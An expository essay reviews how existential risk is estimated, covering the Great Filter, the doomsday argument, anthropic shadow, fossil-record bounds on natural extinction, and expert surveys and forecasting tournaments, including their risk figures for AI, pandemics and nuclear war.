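Extrapolation uses the frequency of smaller events, such as ordinary epidemics, to estimate that of larger ones. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and if any one is enough, they combine them as for the three hazards at the start of this section. A Bayesian network can also represent failures that influence one another, but when Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly.

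Even a clear method can produce unreliable estimates. Two groups used the same model to estimate the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. The model multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million because they interpreted the historical data on laboratory safety differently. One geophysicist compared his estimate of the probability of extreme solar storms with a colleague's and could conclude only that it was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

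Beard and colleagues found that 45 per cent of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence, which many researchers in the field consider the greatest danger. Surveys and forecasting methods can improve on individual opinion, but few sources made good use of them. Many also failed to state how uncertain their estimates were. Beard and colleagues blame this partly on researchers' concern for their reputations, since admitting doubt can make a number look less credible.

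They were most critical of how the field uses existing estimates. Researchers often repeat weak figures when better ones are available. For example, writing on existential risk often cites an estimate of the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions that is higher than most others and that many volcanologists consider too pessimistic.

Baum replied that most of the estimates in the review give the probability of an event such as an eruption or a war, but not the probability that civilisation would collapse as a result. They therefore do not measure existential catastrophe, even under Beard and colleagues' broad definition, which includes such a collapse. He also noted that the methods with the best results are generally the hardest to use, so a small research group can't expect good estimates quickly.

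ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, published five years later, still found reliable evidence mainly for natural hazards, whose extinction risk appears extremely low. For most dangers of human origin, it reports wide uncertainty and little data. It also describes the RHIC results, from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, as probabilities of catastrophe, although the physicists had calculated them as upper bounds on that probability and Kent had warned against confusing the two.

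Baum also questioned how often anyone needs such numbers. An action that would reduce a risk and has no disadvantages is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are often more interested in how a disaster could happen than in its probability, and a fault tree can show them where to intervene even if half its branches have no probabilities.

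## What general evidence says about the total risk

Estimating hazards one at a time misses dangers nobody has thought of and works badly for technologies that do not exist yet. The indirect method avoids both problems by assessing the total risk from facts such as the absence of visible aliens or how long our species has survived. Bostrom thought only a few such facts could constrain estimates of the total risk, but he valued them because they do not depend on guesses about future technology.

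The most alarming of these arguments rely on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world. The argument with the best data is far more reassuring, but it covers only natural disasters.

### The Great Filter

Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argued that this absence is evidence about our own prospects. Living things tend to spread wherever they can survive, and a civilisation able to travel between the stars would probably do the same, since a few willing colonists would be enough. Hanson gave our descendants at least a one in a thousand chance of reaching that stage within a million years, a short time compared with the age of the universe. Colonists would also leave marks, perhaps by taking asteroids apart for materials or surrounding stars with solar collectors, which would change the starlight that reaches us.

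Lifeless physical processes seem to explain everything astronomers observe, so apparently none of the billion trillion or so stars in our past universe has produced a civilisation that spread widely enough for us to notice. Hanson described the path from dead matter to such a civilisation in nine steps: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and a burst of colonisation. At least one of these steps must be extremely improbable. Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from completing the path.

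The lack of any sign of other civilisations is no cause for alarm if the improbable step is behind us, but if it is ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation at about our stage and will probably stop us too.

The fossil record does not show which step was hardest. Life appeared within Earth's first few hundred million years, but this doesn't show that life starts easily. Hanson explained why with an example about picking locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the attempt nearly always fails. It can succeed only if every hard lock opens unusually quickly. When it does succeed, the fourth and fifth locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is ten times harder. Similarly, any planet with observers must have passed all its hard steps before it became uninhabitable, so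 the time a step took is weak evidence of its difficulty.

Hanson counted roughly seven to nine hard biological steps. Nine of these, plus having the right planet and surviving our own era, make eleven. If each step cut the odds by a factor of 100, the combined factor would be 10²², enough to explain why we see no other civilisations among 10²¹ stars. Humanity would then have a 1 per cent chance of surviving our own era. Hanson did not claim that the steps were equally hard, and he suspected that most of the difficulty lay in the biological ones.

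By this reasoning, discovering life elsewhere would be bad news. If cells arose independently on Mars, the steps leading to them must be fairly easy, and the filter must lie later. Microbes that had travelled between Earth and Mars would be much weaker evidence. A signal from an alien civilisation would be worse news than Martian cells, because it would show that life can get through every step up to our own stage. Bostrom's list *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle* includes a 2008 magazine article subtitled "Why I hope the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing".

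A filter ahead of us need not be a disaster. Interstellar travel may be much harder than it looks, in which case civilisations could survive for a very long time without spreading to other stars. Hanson also considered the idea that aliens keep our region as a nature reserve, but thought it would take remarkable coordination among them to stop any from exploiting it.

### Whether the silence is surprising

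In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?", referring to alien civilisations. The conflict between expecting many such civilisations and seeing no sign of them became known as the Fermi paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the expectation came from mishandling uncertainty.

Scientists usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

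N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each term, which treats the guesses as certain.

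Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which nine factors determine whether a star produces a civilisation, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. This is because several factors may be low together, a possibility that is left out when only the best guesses are multiplied.

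They then repeated the exercise with the real equation, using first the spread of published estimates and then their own assessment of the science.

| | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| From published estimates | 30% | 10% |
| From their own assessment | 52% | 38% |
| Their own assessment, after allowing for the silence | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

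The low figures in the last row are based only on the failure to detect signals from nearby stars. The high figures are also based on the absence of colonists, which is stronger evidence but relies on Hanson's assumption that civilisations spread.

Whether the silence should worry us depends on which factor it makes us revise. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligent life is so rare that the galaxy would be empty anyway. Suppose also that there is a separate 1 per cent chance that some danger destroys practically every civilisation before it can spread. The sky will be silent if either is true:

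0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

The danger accounts for 0.01 of that total, so the silence raises its probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 / 0.505, or about 2 per cent. Suppose that explorers then find animals that evolved independently on another planet, and that this discovery lowers the chance that intelligent life is rare to 1 per cent. The probability of silence becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0199, and the probability of the danger rises to about 50 per cent.

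Sandberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they used realistic distributions. Allowing for the silence cut their median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but their median estimate of the lifespan of civilisations by at most a factor of about 2. They concluded that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon die out. That conclusion would change if scientists could narrow their uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, which they might be able to do if they found life that arose independently of ours.

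They put the uncertainty about the origin of life at around 200 orders of magnitude, which a biologist could dispute. Someone confident that life starts easily should find the silence more threatening. Still, they centred their distribution on one origin of life per habitable planet, a high rate that works against their conclusion. Bostrom had reached a similar view in 2002 without the calculation. He thought that known biology allowed the filter to be behind us, and that the argument therefore revealed little about our future until somebody found life elsewhere.

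### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument sharply raised Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) cites the physicist Brandon Carter's version as unpublished, followed by a 1989 article by Leslie and a 1993 version by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott.

Suppose someone draws a ball numbered 7 from an urn that contains either ten numbered balls or ten thousand. The draw makes the small urn much more likely, because a number as low as 7 would rarely come from the large one. The argument treats a person's birth rank, or place in the order of human births, like the number on the ball.

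About 100 billion people have been born so far. Compare a short future, in which 200 billion people ever live, with a long one, in which 200 trillion do. If you are equally likely to be any of them, the chance of having your particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short and 1 in 200 trillion if it is long. Your rank therefore favours the short future by a factor of 1,000. If all the other evidence gives the short future a probability of only 1 per cent, Bayes's rule gives

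P(short | rank) = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91

A risk of 1 per cent has become 91 per cent, without any new information about wars, diseases or machines.

One reply concerns the reference class, the group from which you count as a random draw. The calculation assumes that this class contains every human who will ever live. But the additional people in the long future may differ greatly from us, for example because they have redesigned their minds. If they fall outside the class, it has 200 billion members in both cases, and your birth rank is not evidence for one over the other. There is no agreed way to decide who belongs. The choice also affects what "doom" means, because the class could end when our descendants change into something else, without anyone dying early.

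Another reply uses the self-indication assumption, which says that your existence is itself evidence that many observers exist. Under this assumption, the long future starts with an advantage of 1,000, because it contains 1,000 times as many people you might have been. Birth rank then takes the advantage away:

(0.01 / 0.99) × (1 / 1,000) × 1,000 = 0.01 / 0.99

The probability of a short future returns to 1 per cent. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography, traces this reply to the philosopher Dennis Dieks and lists a proof that the two effects cancel exactly. But the same assumption favours any theory that predicts more observers. A theory that predicts a trillion times as many observers as its rival would start with a trillionfold advantage, however weak the other evidence for it.

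Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, does not accept the starting point of the doomsday argument, which is someone who knows the possible histories of the world but has no idea which person in it they are. Thomas thinks that in ordinary life people should match their beliefs to the known chances. If a fair coin will decide whether humanity has a long future, the probability of heads is 50 per cent. The doomsday argument implies that we should expect the coin to land on the side that leads to fewer people, which seems a good reason to distrust it.

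The doomsday argument still has defenders. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) contends that giving extra weight to universes with larger populations fails as an objection once we account for how observers are spread through space. It concludes that the yearly risk of a global catastrophe is now above 0.2 per cent, which would be 18 per cent over a century. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) examines a related argument based on influence instead of birth rank. According to this argument, we seem to live at a crucial point in history, and being among the most important people who will ever exist would be surprising, but less so if history ended soon. Mogensen believes this version avoids the main flaw of the original but that we can still resist its conclusion.

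Bostrom thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory, but that some conditions for applying it to our case did not hold. Hanson did not dismiss it, but noted that its strength depends much more on extra assumptions than the case for a large filter does. The argument can raise the estimated risk from 1 to 91 per cent or leave it unchanged, depending on a choice that evidence cannot settle, so it is of little use for estimating the total risk.

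### The simulation argument

Future computers might be able to run detailed simulations of people like us. If advanced civilisations ran many of them, simulated people would greatly outnumber unsimulated people. Bostrom concluded from this that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost never reach a posthuman stage, posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

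Anyone who denies living in a simulation must therefore accept one of the first two. The first is an existential catastrophe as the 2002 paper defines it. The second need not be, since our descendants might forbid simulating us or have no interest in it, but it does rule out futures full of free and wealthy individuals with motives like ours. The argument gives no probability for any of the three, so it narrows the range of good futures without providing an estimate of extinction risk.

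### Evidence that only survivors can see

Our species' long survival may be weaker evidence that the world is fairly safe than it seems. It is subject to an observation selection effect, because only places and histories containing observers can be observed.

Such effects are common in everyday life. *Observer selection effects*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of a person who repeatedly chooses at random between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. The person joins each equally often but spends two-thirds of the total waiting time in the slow one. Someone who asks people in queues about their experience will therefore mostly hear from people in the slow queue.

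Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied the idea to natural disasters. Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe in the past, such as a giant volcanic eruption. P is the probability that it happened, before anyone considers our survival, and Q is the probability that humanity would survive it. We exist today, so the history we are in is either one without a catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or one with a catastrophe that people survived, with probability P × Q. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist, is

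P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues use P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, which gives 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11, or about 0.09. Among 1,000 planets like ours, the eruption would happen on 500 and leave people alive on 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption makes 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past.

The true probability is 0.5, which is 5.5 times as large. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter and argue that people who estimate risks from the historical record will underestimate them by a similar factor. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

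They say the missing catastrophes lie in an "anthropic shadow". If an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, we would not be here, so the lack of a crater from such an impact would not show that these asteroids are rare. They expect this bias in estimates of hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors, that are still uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Their examples are impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extremely strong solar flares. Telescope surveys avoid this bias for asteroids. According to Bostrom's list of papers, the journal's editors chose the article as the best of the year.

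### The case against the shadow

The model's arithmetic is correct, but Thomas argues that it addresses the wrong problem. It shows what record of past eruptions survivors should expect to find if they know the eruption rate, whereas someone estimating the risk has the record and needs to infer the rate from it.

Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on a planet where each generation faces an unknown chance of an eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack finds a record of past eruptions, none of which ended all life. Thomas says that if the record is long enough, Jack should conclude that the true chance of an eruption is close to the observed frequency, just as he would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from many tosses.

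An invented case shows how this can be right even though survivors see too few eruptions. Each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. The planet is either dangerous, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, or safer, with a 1 in 11 chance. People have survived for 11 periods and find exactly one eruption.

| | Dangerous planet | Safer planet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
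| Chance of finding exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption favours the dangerous planet by about 4 to 1. But survival itself, in the first row, favours the safer planet by about 280 to 1. Overall, the evidence favours the safer planet by 72 to 1, exactly as it would if the eruptions had been harmless. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues neglect the first row.

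A formula in their own paper supports this. For a longer history with N chances of a disaster, the probability that an observer exists and sees k disasters is

C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

where α is the chance of each disaster, β is the chance that it is lethal, and C(N, k) counts the ways to arrange k disasters among N chances. The need to survive appears only in the last factor, which does not contain α. Once k is known, survival has nothing more to say about how often disasters happen.

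A defender of the anthropic shadow could object that Jack's position is special because he could never have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas therefore adds Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies the same record, but with no selection effect. The only thing Jack knows that Jill does not is "I am Jack", and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes, so if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

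The familiar analogies with fishing nets and survivors are misleading for a related reason. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch is no evidence about small ones. The size of the holes is no evidence about the pond either, but the fact that people have lasted this long is some evidence about the planet.

Thomas acknowledges that the argument relies on a contested view about when to match one's beliefs to known chances, since a fatal eruption affects how many people ever live. It faces the same difficulties here as the doomsday argument. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay, argues that the shadow also disappears under the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist. If that is right, critics of the shadow do not need Thomas's view.

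The debate had been going on informally for some time, and the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *anthropic shadow* lists a post against the idea from June 2022. On the other side, *A Pin and a Balloon* defends a modest version in which the shadow shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. Its more worrying claim is that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. This claim follows from the shadow, so Thomas's objection counts against it too. The critics have the better case, because they can account for the factor of 5.5 and the shadow's defenders have no good answer to Jill.

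### Bounds from the age of planets

Before the term "anthropic shadow" was coined, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to put an upper bound on cosmic risks without using the Earth's survival as evidence. Their work grew out of the debate over the safety of particle accelerators. For black holes and strangelets, they used the survival of other objects in the sky as evidence. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have kept their normal form for 4.6 billion years, and some stars have lasted for more than 10 billion.

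Vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space, needs a different argument, because it would spread as a bubble at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom used a simulation-based estimate of when habitable planets formed and assumed that a region of space escapes destruction until time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the typical time between disasters. If disasters were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which implies that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, 1.6 billion at 99 per cent and 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent.

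*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent 2005) showed that, for most disasters, the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the size of the risk. An asteroid, for example, can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If the danger begins at formation, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers. The formation date is informative only about disasters that would also have kept the planet from forming. Vacuum decay is one, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the formation date only for that case. In it, they thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version.

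Kent also objected to how the risk from accelerators was inferred from the risk of natural disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of 10⁻¹² a year assumes that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Kent pointed out that the factor is only 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report. With a natural risk of at most 10⁻⁹ a year, a factor of 10 would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

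If Thomas is right, the argument from planet formation was unnecessary. No bubble has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, and that alone implies that τ is at least 4.5 billion years at the same 95 per cent level, a stronger bound than the corrected one.

### Bounds from human survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the human fossil record to put an upper limit on the total risk of human extinction from natural causes, including any that scientists have not discovered. They assumed a constant rate of extinction, μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the rate were high, humans would be very unlikely to have survived as long as they have. At 1 in 14,000 a year, for instance, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million.

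| Record | Length in years | Yearly risk ruled out with modest confidence | Yearly risk ruled out with near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | Above 1 in 87,000 | Above 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | Above 1 in 137,000 | Above 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | Above 1 in 870,000 | Above 1 in 140,000 |

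"Modest confidence" means that the record is ten times less likely at that rate than at a rate close to zero, and "near certainty" means that it is a million times less likely. These ratios are not probabilities that the rate is high. As Thomas notes, someone who started with a strong enough belief in a high rate could still hold it after seeing the record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested for a selection effect. A species may need a long time to develop language and science, in which case any species able to study fossils must have a long history. They tried four models of how that ability arises. If it depends on a single chance event, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of 2, however rare the event. When extinction is very likely, the few species that develop science before dying out must do so unusually early, so they would see a short record, whereas ours is long.

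The bounds break down only if scientific ability requires a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered implausible. At a rate of one extinction every 10,000 years, they put humanity's odds of surviving that long at 1 in 200 million, though the survival probability, e⁻²⁰, is nearer 1 in 500 million. It would be strange to allow that much luck in survival but none in how quickly people learned to do science. Some African communities made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

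Thomas reaches the same bounds more directly. Survival up to the point of becoming observers is also evidence, and including it eliminates the correction, even in the fixed-time model.

Other evidence is consistent with this. Fossils suggest a typical mammal extinction rate of at most 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted for over 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

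Volcanoes are the hardest case for the modest bound, because one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, far more often than the bound would allow if each one killed everyone. But communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. If humans had survived it only by extraordinary luck, other species should show more damage.

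Over a century, the bound from the genus *Homo* is about 1 in 8,700, and the modest bound from our own species is about 1 in 870. The actual risk may be much lower. The bounds cover only extinction, not other kinds of existential catastrophe. Civilisation is much younger than the species, so its survival is far weaker evidence about the chance of a natural disaster from which it could never recover.

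### Risks without a track record

In 2002 Bostrom thought human activity created the greatest existential risks, but he left open whether indirect evidence supported this, because he worried about the selection effect. The fossil bounds provide much of the missing evidence about natural risks, but they cannot do the same for new technologies, because our ancestors did not live with them.

The same formula shows that a short survival record rules out few extinction rates. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. By the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risks, surviving those years rules out only extinction rates above about 3 per cent a year. At a rate just below that limit, the probability of extinction within a century would still be about 94 per cent. For a technology that nobody has built, t is zero and e^(−μt) equals 1 at every rate, so the record can't rule out any rate.

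Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater, but they call this judgement much more speculative. They cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on the annual natural risk. Kennedy's odds and the 1 in 1,000 figure are both guesses.

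Some risks are natural in origin but depend on modern conditions. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The fossil record still provides some evidence about these risks. For natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, modern life must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest bound allows, and 870 times as dangerous as the tightest bound allows.

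## Using expert judgement and allowing for bias

Because new technologies have no track record, any estimate of the total risk is mostly a judgement. Published estimates for roughly the next century range from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people were estimating different things.

### Four early figures

To compare two estimates, an analyst has to find out which event each one covers and by what date, whose opinion it is, and how that person reached it.

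Leslie's 30 per cent is one philosopher's judgement of the risk of extinction over five centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, it is equivalent to about 7 per cent per century, because 0.93⁵ is roughly 0.70. A 2021 version of the Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* converts Leslie's figure to about 9 per cent per century, which is too high because it would compound to about 38 per cent over five centuries.

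In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and did not say what period it covered. A 25 per cent risk spread evenly over one century is about 0.29 per cent a year, but over ten centuries it is about a tenth of that. His next paragraph discusses risks over "a couple of centuries or less", which may be the period he had in mind.

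In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that our civilisation would survive to 2100 at 50 per cent, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* Civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct, so Rees's estimate of the risk can be much higher than Leslie's estimate for extinction without contradicting it.

The fourth figure was never meant as an estimate. The British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change (2006) had to decide how much weight to give to costs and benefits in the distant future. One reason to give them less is that nobody may be around to experience them, and the review allowed for this by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Over a century that compounds to

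1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 per cent. Many people would find this number startling in a Treasury document, but it is only an input to a calculation about discounting.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom circulated an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, asking participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The table shows the median answers, so half the respondents gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

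| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
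| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

Respondents' median estimate for a natural pandemic is a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths, while their median for AI is 5 per cent in both columns. They apparently believed that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone else too.

The total is also a little higher than the sum for the listed hazards. The extinction medians add up to 16.6 per cent, excluding nuclear war, which "all wars" already covers. Medians need not add up, because the middle respondent can differ from one question to the next. The list was also incomplete, and respondents suggested other dangers such as a totalitarian world government and ecological collapse.

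Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a question blank because they thought the probability was zero, and counting those blanks as zeros would lower the medians. They also expected several biases to affect the answers. They did not report how many people responded. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably take such risks more seriously than most people do.

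The survey's figures became more widely known than its warnings. The *Database of existential risk estimates*, an online collection, says its compiler was willing to bet that most of its readers had already seen an estimate from the survey. The compiler also thought the survey had played a part in their change of career.

### Ord's one in six

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives what is now probably the best-known estimate of total existential risk, a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Most of this risk comes from unaligned AI, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, while the risk from nuclear war is only 1 in 1,000. Ord said the numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude and were neither precise nor completely objective.

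Ord's total already allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future. That is sensible in a forecast, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to help. If the estimate is low partly because he expects others to work hard on the problem, it is not evidence that the work is unnecessary.

Ord also gave humanity an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. His estimates therefore put the total chance of such a catastrophe at no more than 50 per cent, with at least a third of that risk falling in the next hundred years. Few other estimates show as clearly when their author expects the danger to come.

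### A tournament with prizes

A survey gives respondents little reason to think hard. A forecasting tournament rewards accuracy, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that indicate how the long run will go.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. A little over half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. The rest were experts, mostly in fields related to the risks. Participants made forecasts individually, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers.

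The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted this best earned more. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, a catastrophe was defined as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

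The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

| Hazard | Oxford survey, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
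| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered disease | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural disease | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% |

Ord and the superforecasters agree only loosely on how the risks compare, although Hadshar writes that they agree on this but not on how large the risks are. Both rank AI first, but Ord thinks it is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters about five times. Ord also ranks engineered disease above nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters rated nuclear war seven times as dangerous as an engineered pathogen. Ord's wider definition can account for some of the gap in the totals, but it doesn't obviously explain this reversal.

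The AI experts gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55 per cent, more than seven times the superforecasters' median. The institute reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, which is true in percentage points, but the ratios were nearly the same. Participants who gave high estimates for one hazard also tended to give high estimates for the others. The disagreement therefore seems to be less about AI than about how readily people believe that a hazard of any kind could kill everyone.

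Despite that difference, both groups gave the largest share to AI when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

### Why few people changed their minds

Participants argued for four months, with money offered for persuading others, but the two groups ended about as far apart as they started. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes's rule requires. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. People most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

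In the discussion under the institute's announcement, participants gave more ordinary reasons for the failure to converge. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded from memory, and working in a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames. Another thought written comment threads were unsuited to such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The failure to converge may therefore be due as much to the format as to the people.

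The make-up of the expert group also matters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Worry about existential risk is common among effective altruists, so it is hard to separate expertise from prior concern in such a sample.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This may not mean they are better judges of the risk. Hadshar warns that the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another. They may simply know each other's views, because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

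### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The organisers included short-run questions partly to learn whose long-run views deserve more trust. By 2025 they knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3 per cent likely and experts 8.6 per cent.

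Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on carbon capture, as one would expect if they think that technology in general moves fast.

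Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual participants did much better than members of the public but did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule is a poor guide to extinction risk because it would never predict an extinction, though it would be right every year until one happened.

Short-run accuracy had practically no correlation with long-run estimates of risk, so the results give no reason to prefer either the experts' 6 per cent or the superforecasters' 1 per cent.

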